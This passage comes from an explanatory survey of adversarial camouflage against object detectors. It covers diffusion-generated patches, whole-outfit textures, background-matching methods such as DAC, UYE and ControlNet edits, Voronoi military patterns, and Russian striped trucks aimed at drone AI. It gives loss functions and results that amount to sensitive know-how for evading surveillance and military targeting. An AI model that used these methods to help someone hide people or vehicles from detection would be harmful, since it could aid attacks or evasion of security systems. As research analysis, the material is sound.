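| Plain grey | – | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Conspicuous patch | YOLO | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| NAP | YOLOv2 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
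| Diff-NAT | YOLOv2 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| NAP | the detector tested | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Diff-NAT | the detector tested | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

An attacker who knows the detector seems to lose little by using Diff-NAT instead of the conspicuous patch, and does better on Faster R-CNN. But the conspicuous patch achieved its scores with a single design, while Diff-NAT needed a new one for each detector. When tested on YOLOv3, the Diff-NAT patch made for YOLOv2 left the detector with more than twice the AP that it had against the conspicuous patch. Diffusion has recovered most of the attack strength that NAP gave up when the attacker knows the detector (white-box tests), but much less when the attacker doesn't (black-box tests).

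The comparison with NAP is less certain on YOLOv4-tiny. Yan and colleagues list scores of 0.24 for NAP and 0.10 for Diff-NAT on that detector, but the original NAP paper gives 0.09 for NAP. The two papers' scores for the same NAP patch match on the other five detectors.

Yan and colleagues also asked 45 people to choose the four most natural-looking patches from 16. One Diff-NAT patch got votes from 76% of them. The other five Diff-NAT patches each got between 27% and 38%, while random choices would have given every patch 25%. All 16 patches were adversarial, so the vote ranks them against each other but doesn't show whether any would pass for an ordinary picture.

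Their experiments with fixed prompts complicate the question of which styles leave room for an attack. When the program could change only the starting noise, the prompt made a large difference to AP on YOLOv3:

| Fixed prompt | AP |
|---|---|
| A high-quality image of a dog | 0.24 |
| A photograph of an astronaut riding a horse | 0.25 |
| Cat stretching on sunlit windowsill | 0.54 |
| A sunflower field under a bright blue sky | 0.60 |

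It is unclear why a dog works so much better than a cat. The ranking may depend as much on the starting noise as on the subject. Picture size mattered just as much as the subject. The dog scored 0.57 at 256 by 256 pixels but 0.24 at 512 by 512, perhaps because the diffusion model works better at the larger size. Scores for CNCA's prompts differed by only 0.08, possibly because its adversarial feature can change the picture's content as well as its details.

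Letting the program choose what the pattern depicts works well for a T-shirt, because people wear pictures of almost anything, but less well for a disguised vehicle. An attacker who wants a van to pass as a florist's can't use a pattern that has changed from flowers to parrots, even if it evades the detector better.

### Textures for whole outfits

A patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns around, so other researchers use diffusion models to generate textures that cover all of the clothing. *UV-Attack* (2025) builds a 3D model of a moving person that records which point of the clothing each pixel shows. The method can then put a new texture on the person in any pose, and it searches a diffusion model's inputs for textures that defeat the detector.

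*VFACamou*, from 2026, combines a similar body model with a diffusion model and prompts such as "trunk". It adds penalties that favour military colours and a moderate amount of local contrast. It measures success with a confidence threshold of 50% and a low IoU threshold of 0.1, so the detector's box has to miss the person almost completely for an attack to count as a success.

With textures optimised against Faster R-CNN, VFACamou succeeded 93% of the time on that detector, compared with 43% for UV-Attack. It also did better on all seven other detectors, including YOLOv9 (56% against 5%). With textures optimised against YOLOv8, however, UV-Attack did better on five of the eight detectors, including YOLOv3 (36% against 25%) and YOLOv9 (22% against 14%), which contradicts the paper's claim that VFACamou consistently outperforms its rivals. The choice of which detector to optimise against therefore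 mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

The optimisation used camera angles of 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is low for drone surveillance. A drone directly overhead would see mostly the head and shoulders.

The researchers found that including the naturalness penalties raised the clothes' similarity to the intended colours from 64% to 75%. This measure does not show how people would react to the clothes.

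## Matching the pattern to its surroundings

A graffiti texture may help people accept a car, but they will still see it. To make the car itself harder to see, researchers copy the colours and textures around it. This approach, called background matching, is difficult because the background changes whenever the observer or the car moves.

### One texture, many viewpoints

Owens, Barnes and colleagues (2014), in *Camouflaging an Object from Many Viewpoints*, studied how to hide an object from people, with no detector involved. They photographed each of 37 scenes from about 10 to 25 positions, then looked for a texture that would hide a computer-generated box placed in the scene.

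Hiding the box from a single position is easy. If a program projects the photograph taken from that position onto the box, the box disappears for a viewer there, and viewers nearby will often miss it too. But for viewers farther around the box, it covers a different part of the scene, so the projected picture no longer matches.

Each point on the box can have only one colour, so it can't match two different backgrounds. Suppose a point covers a dark hedge with a brightness of 0.2 in half the photographs and a pale wall with a brightness of 0.8 in the other half. Painting the point mid-grey, at 0.5, gives a squared error of 0.09 in every photograph. Copying the hedge gives an error of 0 in half of them and 0.36 in the rest, which averages 0.18. A program that minimises squared error will therefore choose grey, which matches neither background, although copying the hedge would hide the point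 in half the photographs.

Owens and colleagues compared the two approaches. One of their textures averages the colours from all the photographs, which makes the box blurry. The others copy parts of particular photographs, which can stretch the picture, leave seams where two photographs meet, or create a mismatch along the box's outline. One of these versions hides seams wherever they occur. Another allows them only at the edges between faces, and typically uses one photograph for three faces and a second for the other three.

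About 300 people tested each texture. Each person looked at 37 pictures, about half of which contained a box, and had to say whether there was one and, if so, click on it. The pictures showed scenes from viewpoints that the program hadn't used to make the texture.

| Texture | Wrong answers | Median time to find the box |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 3% | 1.38 s |
| Average of all photographs | 9% | 1.70 s |
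| Photographs copied in random order | 25% | 2.59 s |
| Photographs with the most direct views copied first | 28% | 2.66 s |
| Seams hidden everywhere | 30% | 2.90 s |
| Seams only at the box's edges | 30% | 3.25 s |

Copying photographs worked much better than averaging them. With the texture that hides seams everywhere, people missed the box in 46% of the pictures that contained one. (The table's 30% also includes pictures without a box, where people made fewer mistakes.)

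Guo and colleagues improved on this by training a neural network to choose the colours. One loss rewards matching the photographs, and another rewards fooling a second network that classifies parts of the picture as containing the object or not. People failed to find boxes with this texture 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best older texture. For animal shapes, the figures were 62% and 53%.

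Each of these textures is made for a particular spot, so they suit a stationary object like a utility box better than a car.

Driving also exposes the car to different light and weather. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine weather conditions and several continuous camera paths, and found that the attacks from CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA all became less effective. A pattern that relies on matching its background, which these do not, can also fail by losing that match. *VFACamou* accounts for some of this variation by estimating the light in each background photograph and simulating the clothes under it. This can help the optimiser find a more robust pattern, but the colours are fixed once printed.

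### Sun and colleagues' dual camouflage

Sun and colleagues try to match a type of scene instead of one exact place. Their method, DAC, first makes a texture that blends in and then alters it to fool a detector. They tested it mainly on a simulated person in a snowy valley, a forest and a desert.

1. The program renders the person from many directions and compares each picture with photographs of the scene. It adjusts the texture to minimise the average squared difference over all pairs of rendered pictures and scene pictures.
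2. The 3D model's surface consists of 1,840 small flat faces. The attacker chooses how many of them the program may repaint.
3. The program repaints those faces to fool YOLOv3 and leaves the rest alone.

The loss in the last step is

L = L_adv + λ₁ Σ (T_local − T_global)² + λ₂ L_smooth

L_adv is YOLOv3's objectness score. The second term compares the repainted faces (T_local) with the original blending texture (T_global), and the third is a smoothness penalty.

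The first step has the same weakness as the hedge and wall example, because comparing each point with many backgrounds pulls its colour towards an average. That average may work well in a desert, where most of the scene is a similar colour, but less well on a street with red buses and white shopfronts.

Repainting fewer faces preserves more of the blending texture but gives the attack less area to change. Sun and colleagues choose the best faces using differential evolution, a search method that doesn't need gradients. It starts with 20 random selections of faces and runs the attack on each. It then creates new selections by altering and combining the old ones. Each new selection replaces an old one if YOLOv3 detects the person less often with it. Ten rounds require about 220 runs of the attack.

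In one scene, using a search to choose which faces to repaint worked better than choosing them at random. Repainting 800 faces chosen by differential evolution gave an ASR of 67%, compared with 59% for 800 random faces and 65% for 1,600 random faces.

The main results come from repainting all 1,840 faces. Each cell gives the ASR on YOLOv3, followed by the mean squared difference from the scene in brackets:

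| Texture | Snowy valley | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clothes | 0% (858) | 0% (729) | 0% (1,377) |
| CAMOU | 36% (1,528) | 22% (1,393) | 43% (2,019) |
| AdvCam | 47% (736) | 75% (881) | 47% (1,225) |
| Blending texture only | 27% (252) | 31% (169) | 70% (118) |
| Blending and attack optimised together | 69% (408) | 69% (389) | 84% (833) |
| DAC | 75% (327) | 76% (299) | 90% (525) |

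The blending texture made YOLOv3 miss the person in 27% to 70% of pictures, although the program made it without using a detector. In the desert, it was more effective than CAMOU and AdvCam, both of which Sun and colleagues had optimised to fool detectors. Optimising in two stages also gave a stronger attack and a closer match than optimising everything at once.

The second stage increased the difference from the scene by about 30% in the snowy valley and more than fourfold in the desert, although Sun and colleagues say it doesn't impair naturalness. They didn't test whether people would notice the difference.

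The attack also carried over unevenly to other detectors. It made YOLOv5 miss the person in 87% to 93% of pictures, but Faster R-CNN in only 23% to 49%. In the desert, AdvCam did better than DAC against Faster R-CNN, with a success rate of 33% compared with 23%.

For a moving target, Sun and colleagues suggest colour-changing clothes, an idea inspired by a chameleon-like robot. They simulated this by making a separate blending texture for each scene picture while keeping the attack pattern the same. The squared difference fell by only about 10, and in most cases the attack became slightly weaker. Even a colour-changing surface would therefore gain little if much of it had to show a fixed attack pattern.

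### How UYE diverts attention

Xie and colleagues use a similar first stage in UYE, fitting a car's texture to 300 pictures of simulated city streets. In the second stage, they try to move the attention of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, away from the car rather than attack a detector directly. They expect this to work on many detectors because all of them have to focus on an object to find it.

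DINOv2 sometimes highlights the background instead of the object, so the program uses a small extra layer trained to correct this. It then makes one attention map from the whole picture and another from four overlapping parts, and combines them, giving the second twice the weight.

Call the combined map A, and let M be 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The first attack term measures how well the attention overlaps with the car:

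L_iou = Σ (A × M) ÷ Σ (A + M − A × M)

The second subtracts a tenth of the average attention on the background (A_b) from the average attention on the car (A_f):

L_attn = A_f − 0.1 × A_b

Suppose the map has 16 squares and the car fills four of them. If attention is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, L_iou and L_attn both equal 1. If a new texture lowers attention on the car to 0.2 and raises it to 0.3 elsewhere, L_iou falls to 0.8 ÷ 7.6 = 0.11 and L_attn falls to 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17.

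Three more terms protect the appearance:

L = L_iou + L_attn + 0.0001 × L_dif + 0.1 × L_per + 0.0001 × L_smo

L_dif is the distance from the blending texture, and L_smo is a smoothness penalty. L_per penalises pictures that get a low score from the network trained to predict GPT-4o's naturalness ratings.

Xie and colleagues tested the patterns on 3,000 simulated pictures. The table gives AP@0.5 for four detectors, including GroundingDINO, which detects objects that match a text description. The last column gives the volunteers' naturalness ratings. TPA is another attack on attention maps.

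| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 | – |
| Blending texture only | 0.247 | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 | – |
| CAMOU | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.448 | 0.225 | 2.42 |
| DAS | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.146 | 2.55 |
| FCA | 0.151 | 0.212 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 3.73 |
| TPA | 0.182 | 0.291 | 0.478 | 0.232 | 4.80 |
| LAP | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.557 | 3.65 |
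| NAP | 0.382 | 0.313 | 0.543 | 0.495 | 3.50 |
| UPC | 0.370 | 0.382 | 0.479 | 0.356 | 5.83 |
| DAC | 0.235 | 0.280 | 0.490 | 0.252 | 6.13 |
| UYE | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 6.02 |

UYE is a strong attack, especially since Xie and colleagues didn't optimise it against any of these detectors. DAS did slightly better than UYE against Faster R-CNN, and FCA did slightly better against YOLOv8, but volunteers rated both as much less natural.

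DAC and UYE are nearly tied on naturalness, with DAC slightly ahead, so the ratings don't support the paper's claim that UYE has "superior invisibility to humans compared to DAC". UYE's advantage is that it evades all four detectors considerably better than DAC does.

The blending texture alone cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 0.479 to 0.247, about two-thirds of UYE's reduction. The share was more than half on GroundingDINO, less than a third on YOLOv8 and less than a fifth on Co-DETR. DAC was hardly better than the blending texture on Faster R-CNN but much better on YOLOv8, possibly because DAC was optimised against an older YOLO model.

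Xie and colleagues also combine the detection and perception results into one score. UYE scores highest at 0.83, followed by the blending texture at 0.66. The volunteers didn't rate the blending texture in this round, but gave it the highest rating in the earlier round of seven camouflages. Turning the texture into UYE also raised DeepGaze's prediction of how much attention people would give the car, from 0.27 to 0.36.

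### Editing photographs with ControlNet

Fang, Gong and colleagues edit photographs of vehicles in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They use ControlNet, an add-on that guides Stable Diffusion with extra inputs such as the shape of an object. Their method can copy either of two things:

- **The immediate surroundings.** The program takes a narrow band of the photograph around the vehicle and copies its style. A car on gravel comes out looking like gravel.
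- **A typical element of the scene.** AI models sort the photographs into five types of scene and help choose something common in each. In the aerial photographs, cars in residential areas imitate houses, cars in car parks imitate trees, and cars on motorways imitate grass.

Copying the immediate surroundings gives a closer match, but only in one place. It also works less well in photographs taken from the ground, where the band around a car may include the road, a distant building and the sky. A pattern based on a typical element of the scene, such as grass, doesn't have to match what is beside the vehicle, so it can work in more places, although a grass-coloured car can stand out clearly against a grey motorway.

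Training has two stages. The first teaches the model to repaint vehicles without considering a detector:

L₁ = L_struct + α L_s + β L_b

L_struct compares the lightness of the original and repainted vehicles, which helps preserve the panels and shadows. L_s is a style loss that compares the average strength of each image feature on the vehicle and in the reference. L_b makes the model reproduce the background too, which helps it match the immediate surroundings, but L_b isn't used for typical elements.

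This style loss is looser than AdvCam's. In the rust example, pattern B has the right average amounts of orange and roughness, so it would score a perfect 0 even though the two never occur together. Real networks also have features that respond to combinations of colour and texture, which makes such mistakes less likely.

The second stage adds the attack:

L₂ = L₁ + λ L_adv + γ L_c

L_adv is low when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. L_c keeps the colours close to those from the first stage. Without it, the model shifted the colours to help the attack, which barely changed the style loss. The trained model can edit a new photograph in about seven seconds.

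Fang and colleagues tested the method on aerial photographs from New Zealand and on everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection. They used Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, a detector with a newer type of network. These are the AP@0.5 scores as percentages:

| Photographs | Detector | Style copied from | Unaltered | Style only | Style and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | surroundings | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
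| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | typical element | 98.3 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | surroundings | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | typical element | 97.8 | 52.9 | 11.1 |
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | surroundings | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | typical element | 85.6 | 65.1 | 16.6 |
| Everyday | ViTDet | surroundings | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| Everyday | ViTDet | typical element | 91.4 | 72.1 | 12.5 |

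(The supplement, which is the source of the "style only" column, misplaces some of the final results. It may also have swapped that column's two scores for Faster R-CNN on aerial photographs.)

The attack is far stronger than two older methods that Fang and colleagues adapted from attacks on classifiers. On the aerial photographs, Faster R-CNN still had an AP of about 90% against AdvCam and 66% to 73% against Diff-PGD, a diffusion-based method. The new edits also worked on detectors not used in training. Edits made to fool Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8's AP from 95% to 19% on aerial photographs and from 91% to 39% on everyday ones.

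The same edits fooled AI models that process images. When asked whether an aerial photograph contained a vehicle, the models were right 96% of the time for the unaltered photographs and 11% for the edited ones. People might also struggle to find the cars, because each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground and a typical car is only about 36 pixels long. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether they could.

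They tested whether a design based on a typical element still works when the vehicle moves. They pasted edited vehicles into five new backgrounds of the same type, with different weather and seasons. Faster R-CNN's AP was 99.5% with the original vehicles and 38.2% with the edited ones. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on one exact background, but the test didn't vary the viewpoint.

These scores are not directly comparable with UYE's. UYE has to use one texture for every view of a car, while this method makes a new design for each photograph. It can also edit anything within the vehicle's outline, apparently including the windows and tyres. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the vehicle's 3D shape or materials, and their only physical test was a small one with a projector.

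In the preference study, the new method won 53.1% of the choices when the reference was the immediate surroundings and 85.3% when it was typical elements. On aerial photographs with the immediate surroundings as the reference, it did only about as well as Diff-PGD. Participants judged only the match to the reference, not whether they would notice the vehicle.

In a second survey, participants chose which vehicle looked most natural in the scene. They picked the full method's version 71% of the time for aerial photographs and 95% for everyday ones. This question is closer to ordinary inconspicuousness, but participants compared the full method only with versions of it that had parts removed, so the results don't show how natural the vehicle looks beside an unedited car.

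### Why blending in can weaken a detector

In all three projects, copying the surroundings weakened detectors even before the researchers added an attack. One likely reason is that detectors, like people, use the contrast between an object and its background. A sand-coloured person in a desert has a faint outline, so the detector has fewer visible edges to use.

But low contrast can't be the only reason these patterns work. On the aerial photographs, copying a typical element lowered ViTDet's AP to 53%, while copying the immediate surroundings lowered it only to 85%, even though that was the closer match. Detectors also learn what cars usually look like, and a car with the texture of a tree is unusual wherever it is parked. Even random colours weakened YOLOv3's detection in Suryanto and colleagues' tests.

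Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each pattern in a scene it wasn't designed to match. If a forest pattern weakened the detector as much in a desert as in a forest, its unfamiliar look would probably matter more than its match with the background. None of the three papers reports this test.

The effect isn't reliable on real surfaces either. When Xie and colleagues put their blending texture on a toy truck, YOLOv8's AP rose from 0.74 to 0.90.

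Comparing an attack only with an unpainted car therefore overstates the effect of the optimisation. The fairer baseline is a car with the same blending texture and no attack, since an attacker could use that texture without knowing anything about the detector. It would also be hard to prove that the owner meant to fool a detector, because the texture would be ordinary camouflage.

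## Military disruptive patterns and fixed colour palettes

Armies already cover trucks and uniforms in irregular blotches, so an adversarial pattern that looked like ordinary military camouflage would not seem suspicious on an army truck. Defence researchers took up adversarial camouflage early. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) cites *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), in which Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues at Norway's defence research institute applied it to frigates. People recognise a frigate whatever its paint, so trucks and soldiers are a harder test of the disguise.

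### What the pattern has to look like

Someone repainting a truck may have only four colours of paint, while a 256 by 256 pixel texture from the usual optimisation can contain thousands. A military pattern also consists of patches large enough to paint or print. *VFACamou* describes effective military patterns as having moderate local contrast and irregular shapes at several sizes. These requirements rule out much of what an optimiser would otherwise use, including pixel noise and bright pink next to lime green.

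Three projects have tried to design adversarial clothing within such limits, but none worked from an army's actual specification. They therefore test whether an adversarial pattern can look like camouflage in general. A soldier who sees the same issued pattern every day might still notice that the patches were wrong.

### Moving seed points instead of pixels

A Voronoi diagram starts with points, called seeds, scattered over a surface. Each remaining point takes the colour of its nearest seed, which divides the surface into polygons. Moving a seed shifts the borders around it.

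*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses 256 seed points on a square of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers fix the colours beforehand, so the program adjusts only the two coordinates of each seed. That makes 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 if it chose the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The pattern resembles splinter camouflage, a military style made of angular shards.

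The nearest-seed rule doesn't give the loop useful gradients. When a seed moves slightly, most pixels keep their colour and a few at the border switch completely. The researchers therefore blend the seeds' colours, giving seed i the weight

w_i = e^(−d_i/τ) ÷ Σ_k e^(−d_k/τ)

where d_i is the distance from the pixel to seed i, and τ controls the amount of blending. Suppose a pixel is 10 pixels from a green seed and 12 from a brown one. If τ is 2, the pixel comes out 73% green and 27% brown. If τ is 0.2, it is more than 99.99% green. A low τ gives crisp polygons whose borders still move smoothly with the seeds.

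In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one behind NAP) had already used a version of this for AdvCaT, a pattern for T-shirts and trousers that imitates the small rectangular blocks of digital camouflage. The nearby seeds set only the probability of each colour, and the program then draws the pixel's colour at random by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of each probability and picking the colour with the highest total. If a pixel has a 70% chance of being green and a 30% chance of being brown, brown wins when its random number beats green's by at least 0.85.

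The program can also adjust some of these random numbers, which lets it put individual flecks where they help the attack. A setting called λ controls the balance between fixed and adjustable numbers. Hu and colleagues found that raising λ strengthened the attack but made the pattern look less like camouflage. (As printed, their formula gives the program less freedom as λ rises, so they have probably reversed one of the two.)

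A further penalty stops the polygons from becoming too small. For every pair of seeds of the same colour, it adds

e^(−d²/σ²)

where d is the distance between them and σ is a constant. Two seeds in the same place cost 1, two seeds σ apart cost 0.37, and two seeds 2σ apart cost 0.02. The penalty therefore spreads the seeds out.

### How ordinary the clothes look

Hu and colleagues showed 93 people pictures of eight T-shirts, identical except for their patterns, and asked for naturalness ratings from 1 to 7.

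| Pattern | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary texture, not camouflage | 6.08 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 |
| NAP | 2.54 |
| Four conspicuous attacks | 1.69 to 2.05 |

Unlike most others, this study compares an adversarial pattern with a harmless one in the same style. AdvCaT scored only 0.16 below ordinary camouflage, a gap that could be chance given how much the ratings varied. Wearing any camouflage lowered the score by about a point, so if the raters found AdvCaT slightly odd, it was mostly because it was camouflage.

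NAP's low score is partly due to the set-up. Hu and colleagues repeated each patch all over the clothes so that it would work from more angles, and they concede that a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird repeated all over it. Camouflage doesn't have this problem because people expect it to cover the whole garment.

The Fraunhofer researchers write that people can't distinguish their optimised patterns from regular Voronoi patterns, but they don't report testing this with people. The claim is plausible, since both have the same colours and number of seeds. But it would only show that the optimisation is hard to see. People might still find straight-edged polygons strange on a uniform, particularly in an army that wears rounded blotches. The researchers suggest trying other styles, such as Flecktarn, the German forces' spotted pattern.

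### How well the patterns evade detectors

AdvCaT is also a strong attack, at least in Hu and colleagues' own simulation. They counted an attack as successful if Faster R-CNN drew no "person" box that overlapped the wearer by more than a set IoU. The choice of threshold changes the ranking:

| Pattern | ASR, IoU threshold 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| NAP, repeated | 42% | 44% | 67% |
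| AdvTexture | 1% | 22% | 100% |
| AdvCaT | 95% | 99% | 100% |

The detector still found people wearing AdvTexture, an earlier and far more conspicuous design, but it drew the boxes badly, often much too large. Those boxes counted as misses at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, so AdvTexture's score looked perfect even though a guard watching the screen would see a box appear. AdvCaT usually prevented any box from appearing.

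Faster R-CNN still easily found people in random camouflage, so nearly all of AdvCaT's effect came from the placement of the patches, not the camouflage style. By contrast, copying the scenery or painting cars in random colours weakened detectors even without an attack. This difference makes sense if Faster R-CNN's training photographs included plenty of people in patterned clothes.

With that placement, success rates varied widely between detectors. The pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN succeeded 92% of the time on the closely related Mask R-CNN, 65% on Deformable DETR and 23% on YOLOv3. A separate version optimised against YOLOv3 reached 95% on it, so camouflage can fool YOLOv3, but the wearer would have to know which detector was in use.

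Cloth is harder to simulate than a car door because it stretches and folds. A T-shirt is made of flat pieces, and two points that touch at a seam can be far apart on the printed sheet, so distorting the sheet can put colours from the back of the shirt on a sleeve. Hu and colleagues made a second map in which neighbouring points on the shirt stay next to each other. The program distorts the pattern on that map, then looks up the colours on the original sheet, which keeps the true distances needed for printing and cutting.

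Three actors wore three sets of printed and tailored clothes. Against Faster R-CNN, random camouflage had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, AdvCaT without simulated stretching had 19%, and AdvCaT with it had 86%. The ASR stayed above 61.5% within four metres of the camera, which is close for a security camera and far closer than most drones would be.

In a later rerun reported in *VFACamou*, AdvCaT's ASR on Faster R-CNN was 3.6%, compared with 99% in Hu and colleagues' simulation at the same IoU threshold. The rerun used a different body model and a wide range of poses. AdvCaT depends on the cut of its garment, so moving it to a different body may have disrupted the pattern. Even if that explains the gap, the result suggests that a high score in one simulation is weak evidence of how the pattern would do in another.

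The Fraunhofer study measured AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than AP@0.5 and gives lower scores for the same detector. Its baseline was a random Voronoi pattern in the same colours, which isolates the effect of moving the seeds. The researchers optimised the patterns against YOLOv10b, a small version of YOLOv10:

| Test | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
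| Patch pasted onto people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| Clothes of simulated people | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Same people on new backgrounds | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.38 to 0.51 |

The ranges cover five palettes. Poor training alone doesn't explain the small effect in the first row, because patterns optimised on whole outfits did hardly better when the researchers pasted them on as patches. Patterns optimised as pasted patches lowered AP by only 0.06 to 0.08 when applied to whole outfits. The patterns seem to need both a large area and training on that area.

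The clothing patterns also worked on other YOLO models, lowering AP by about 0.37 on average, with drops ranging from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. All the models are from the YOLO series, although the abstract describes this as transfer "across detector families". AdvCaT's results suggest that a detector of a different design could be much harder to fool.

The Fraunhofer researchers "explicitly do not claim physical stealth". They haven't printed the patterns, and they leave printability, colour calibration, fabric folds and human factors to later studies.

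### Why the palette can't be swapped

Armies often use one design in several colourways, such as green for woodland and tan for desert. When the Fraunhofer team changed the palette of its adversarial patterns but kept the polygons, the patterns lost their adversarial effect and did about as well as random ones. Each colourway would need its own optimisation, which would take more work than recolouring one design and would produce different shapes.

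Small errors in a single colour were less damaging. In one woodland pattern, lightening the darkest green until it was almost lime raised AP by about 0.17, while changing its saturation made little difference. Shifting another green towards cyan would have strengthened the attack, but cyan would stand out in a forest. Fading and mud change all the colours at once. The study changed one colour at a time or replaced the whole palette, so it doesn't show how well a faded or muddy pattern would work.

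The choice of palette mattered less than might be expected. On clothes, every palette allowed a drop of at least 0.3. The largest drop, 0.43, came from a night palette, partly because the detector found people in the random night pattern more easily to begin with. An attack can evidently be effective with only a few drab colours, provided the program can place the patches freely.

### Penalties for colour and contrast

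*VFACamou* uses a diffusion model instead of seeds, and penalises textures that don't look military. One penalty compares the texture with a list of reference colours, including jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey:

L_color = Σ_k w_k × min ‖C_tex − C_k‖²

C_k is a reference colour, w_k is its weight for the place where the clothes will be worn, and C_tex is a colour in the texture. As printed, the formula uses the distance from each reference colour to its closest match in the texture, so a texture with one spot of each reference colour could score zero even if the rest were orange. Comparing every pixel with its nearest reference colour, as ACTIVE does with background colours, would prevent this. The *VFACamou* code may make that comparison.

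The other penalty sets a target for local variance, a measure of how much brightness or colour varies within a small window:

L_pattern = average over window sizes of (local variance − target)²

Suppose the target variance is 0.01, which is the variance of a window where half the pixels have a brightness of 0.3 and half have 0.5. That window receives no penalty. A window split evenly between black and white has a variance of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.058, while a plain window has a penalty of 0.0001. The penalty therefore discourages harsh contrast far more than it discourages flat paint.

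Variance is a rough guide to camouflage because it doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A window small enough to fit inside a real blotch has almost no variance, while random speckle in the same two shades has about the same variance at every window size. Speckle could therefore meet a single variance target better than real blotches do. The penalty doesn't prevent this, though the diffusion model probably prevents most speckle.

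The researchers trained the texture on people of different apparent sizes to imitate a drone at different heights. Without this, the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%. They also printed the texture on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone, and reported that the clothes still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed.

The abstract says that the method reduces "human detection rates", but the paper reports no test with human observers. Its only evidence on appearance is the colour similarity score, and it gives no figure for how much the penalties weaken the attack.

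### Russia's striped trucks

A standard camouflage scheme may reassure a sentry because the truck looks like every other army truck, but it is a disadvantage against a detector trained to find military vehicles. An expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) points out that Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, which become part of what the model learns to recognise.

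In 2026, Russia tried the opposite, painting trucks in bold stripes that pro-Russian bloggers began reporting in late May. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 article, shows a photograph of a Kamaz truck that circulated on Telegram on 31 May. The blogger who posted it said the paint was meant to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* identifies Ural and Kamaz trucks in two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. Both patterns are painted in white over the usual dark green and cover the wheels and tyres, which most simulated camouflage leaves bare.

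The photographs show that the trucks exist, but the purpose of the paint is a reasonable inference. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that it was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". Public accounts of whether the paint works rely on expert opinion, not on measured detection rates or losses.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gives the main explanation in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. Because the stripes only have to be unfamiliar and needn't exploit any particular detector, a crew can apply them with a brush and nobody has to run an optimisation loop.

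Simulations offer some support for this. In Suryanto and colleagues' tests, random colours noticeably weakened YOLOv3 but had much less effect on the newer YOLOv7. Both detectors had learned to find civilian cars in everyday photographs, so the effect on a drone's software could be larger or smaller.

Humphreys also warns that any one paint job would work only briefly, because the drones' developers could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts hold the same view of vivid patterns in general. A bold scheme makes retraining easier, since anyone who photographs the truck can tell that the pattern is new. The swirls may be an attempt to stay ahead of retraining, although nobody has confirmed that. A pattern that passed for standard camouflage might last longer because the developers wouldn't know there was anything to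 retrain on.

The stripes sacrifice almost all concealment from human observers. White on dark green is conspicuous on a summer road, and Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote human pilots still fly the battlefield drones. A pilot watching the video could spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. The paint makes most sense where software must find the target by itself or keep tracking it during the final approach.

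Paint also does little to hide a truck's heat. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends partly on whether the drone combines its ordinary camera with a thermal one, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's thermal signature. Hiding from several sensors at once is difficult. AZoM's *AI Tools Optimize Material Compositions for Multi-Channel Signature Control* (2026), summarising a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, explains that the properties that help a material absorb radar may conflict with those needed to suppress heat.

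### CephCam's octopus-inspired screens

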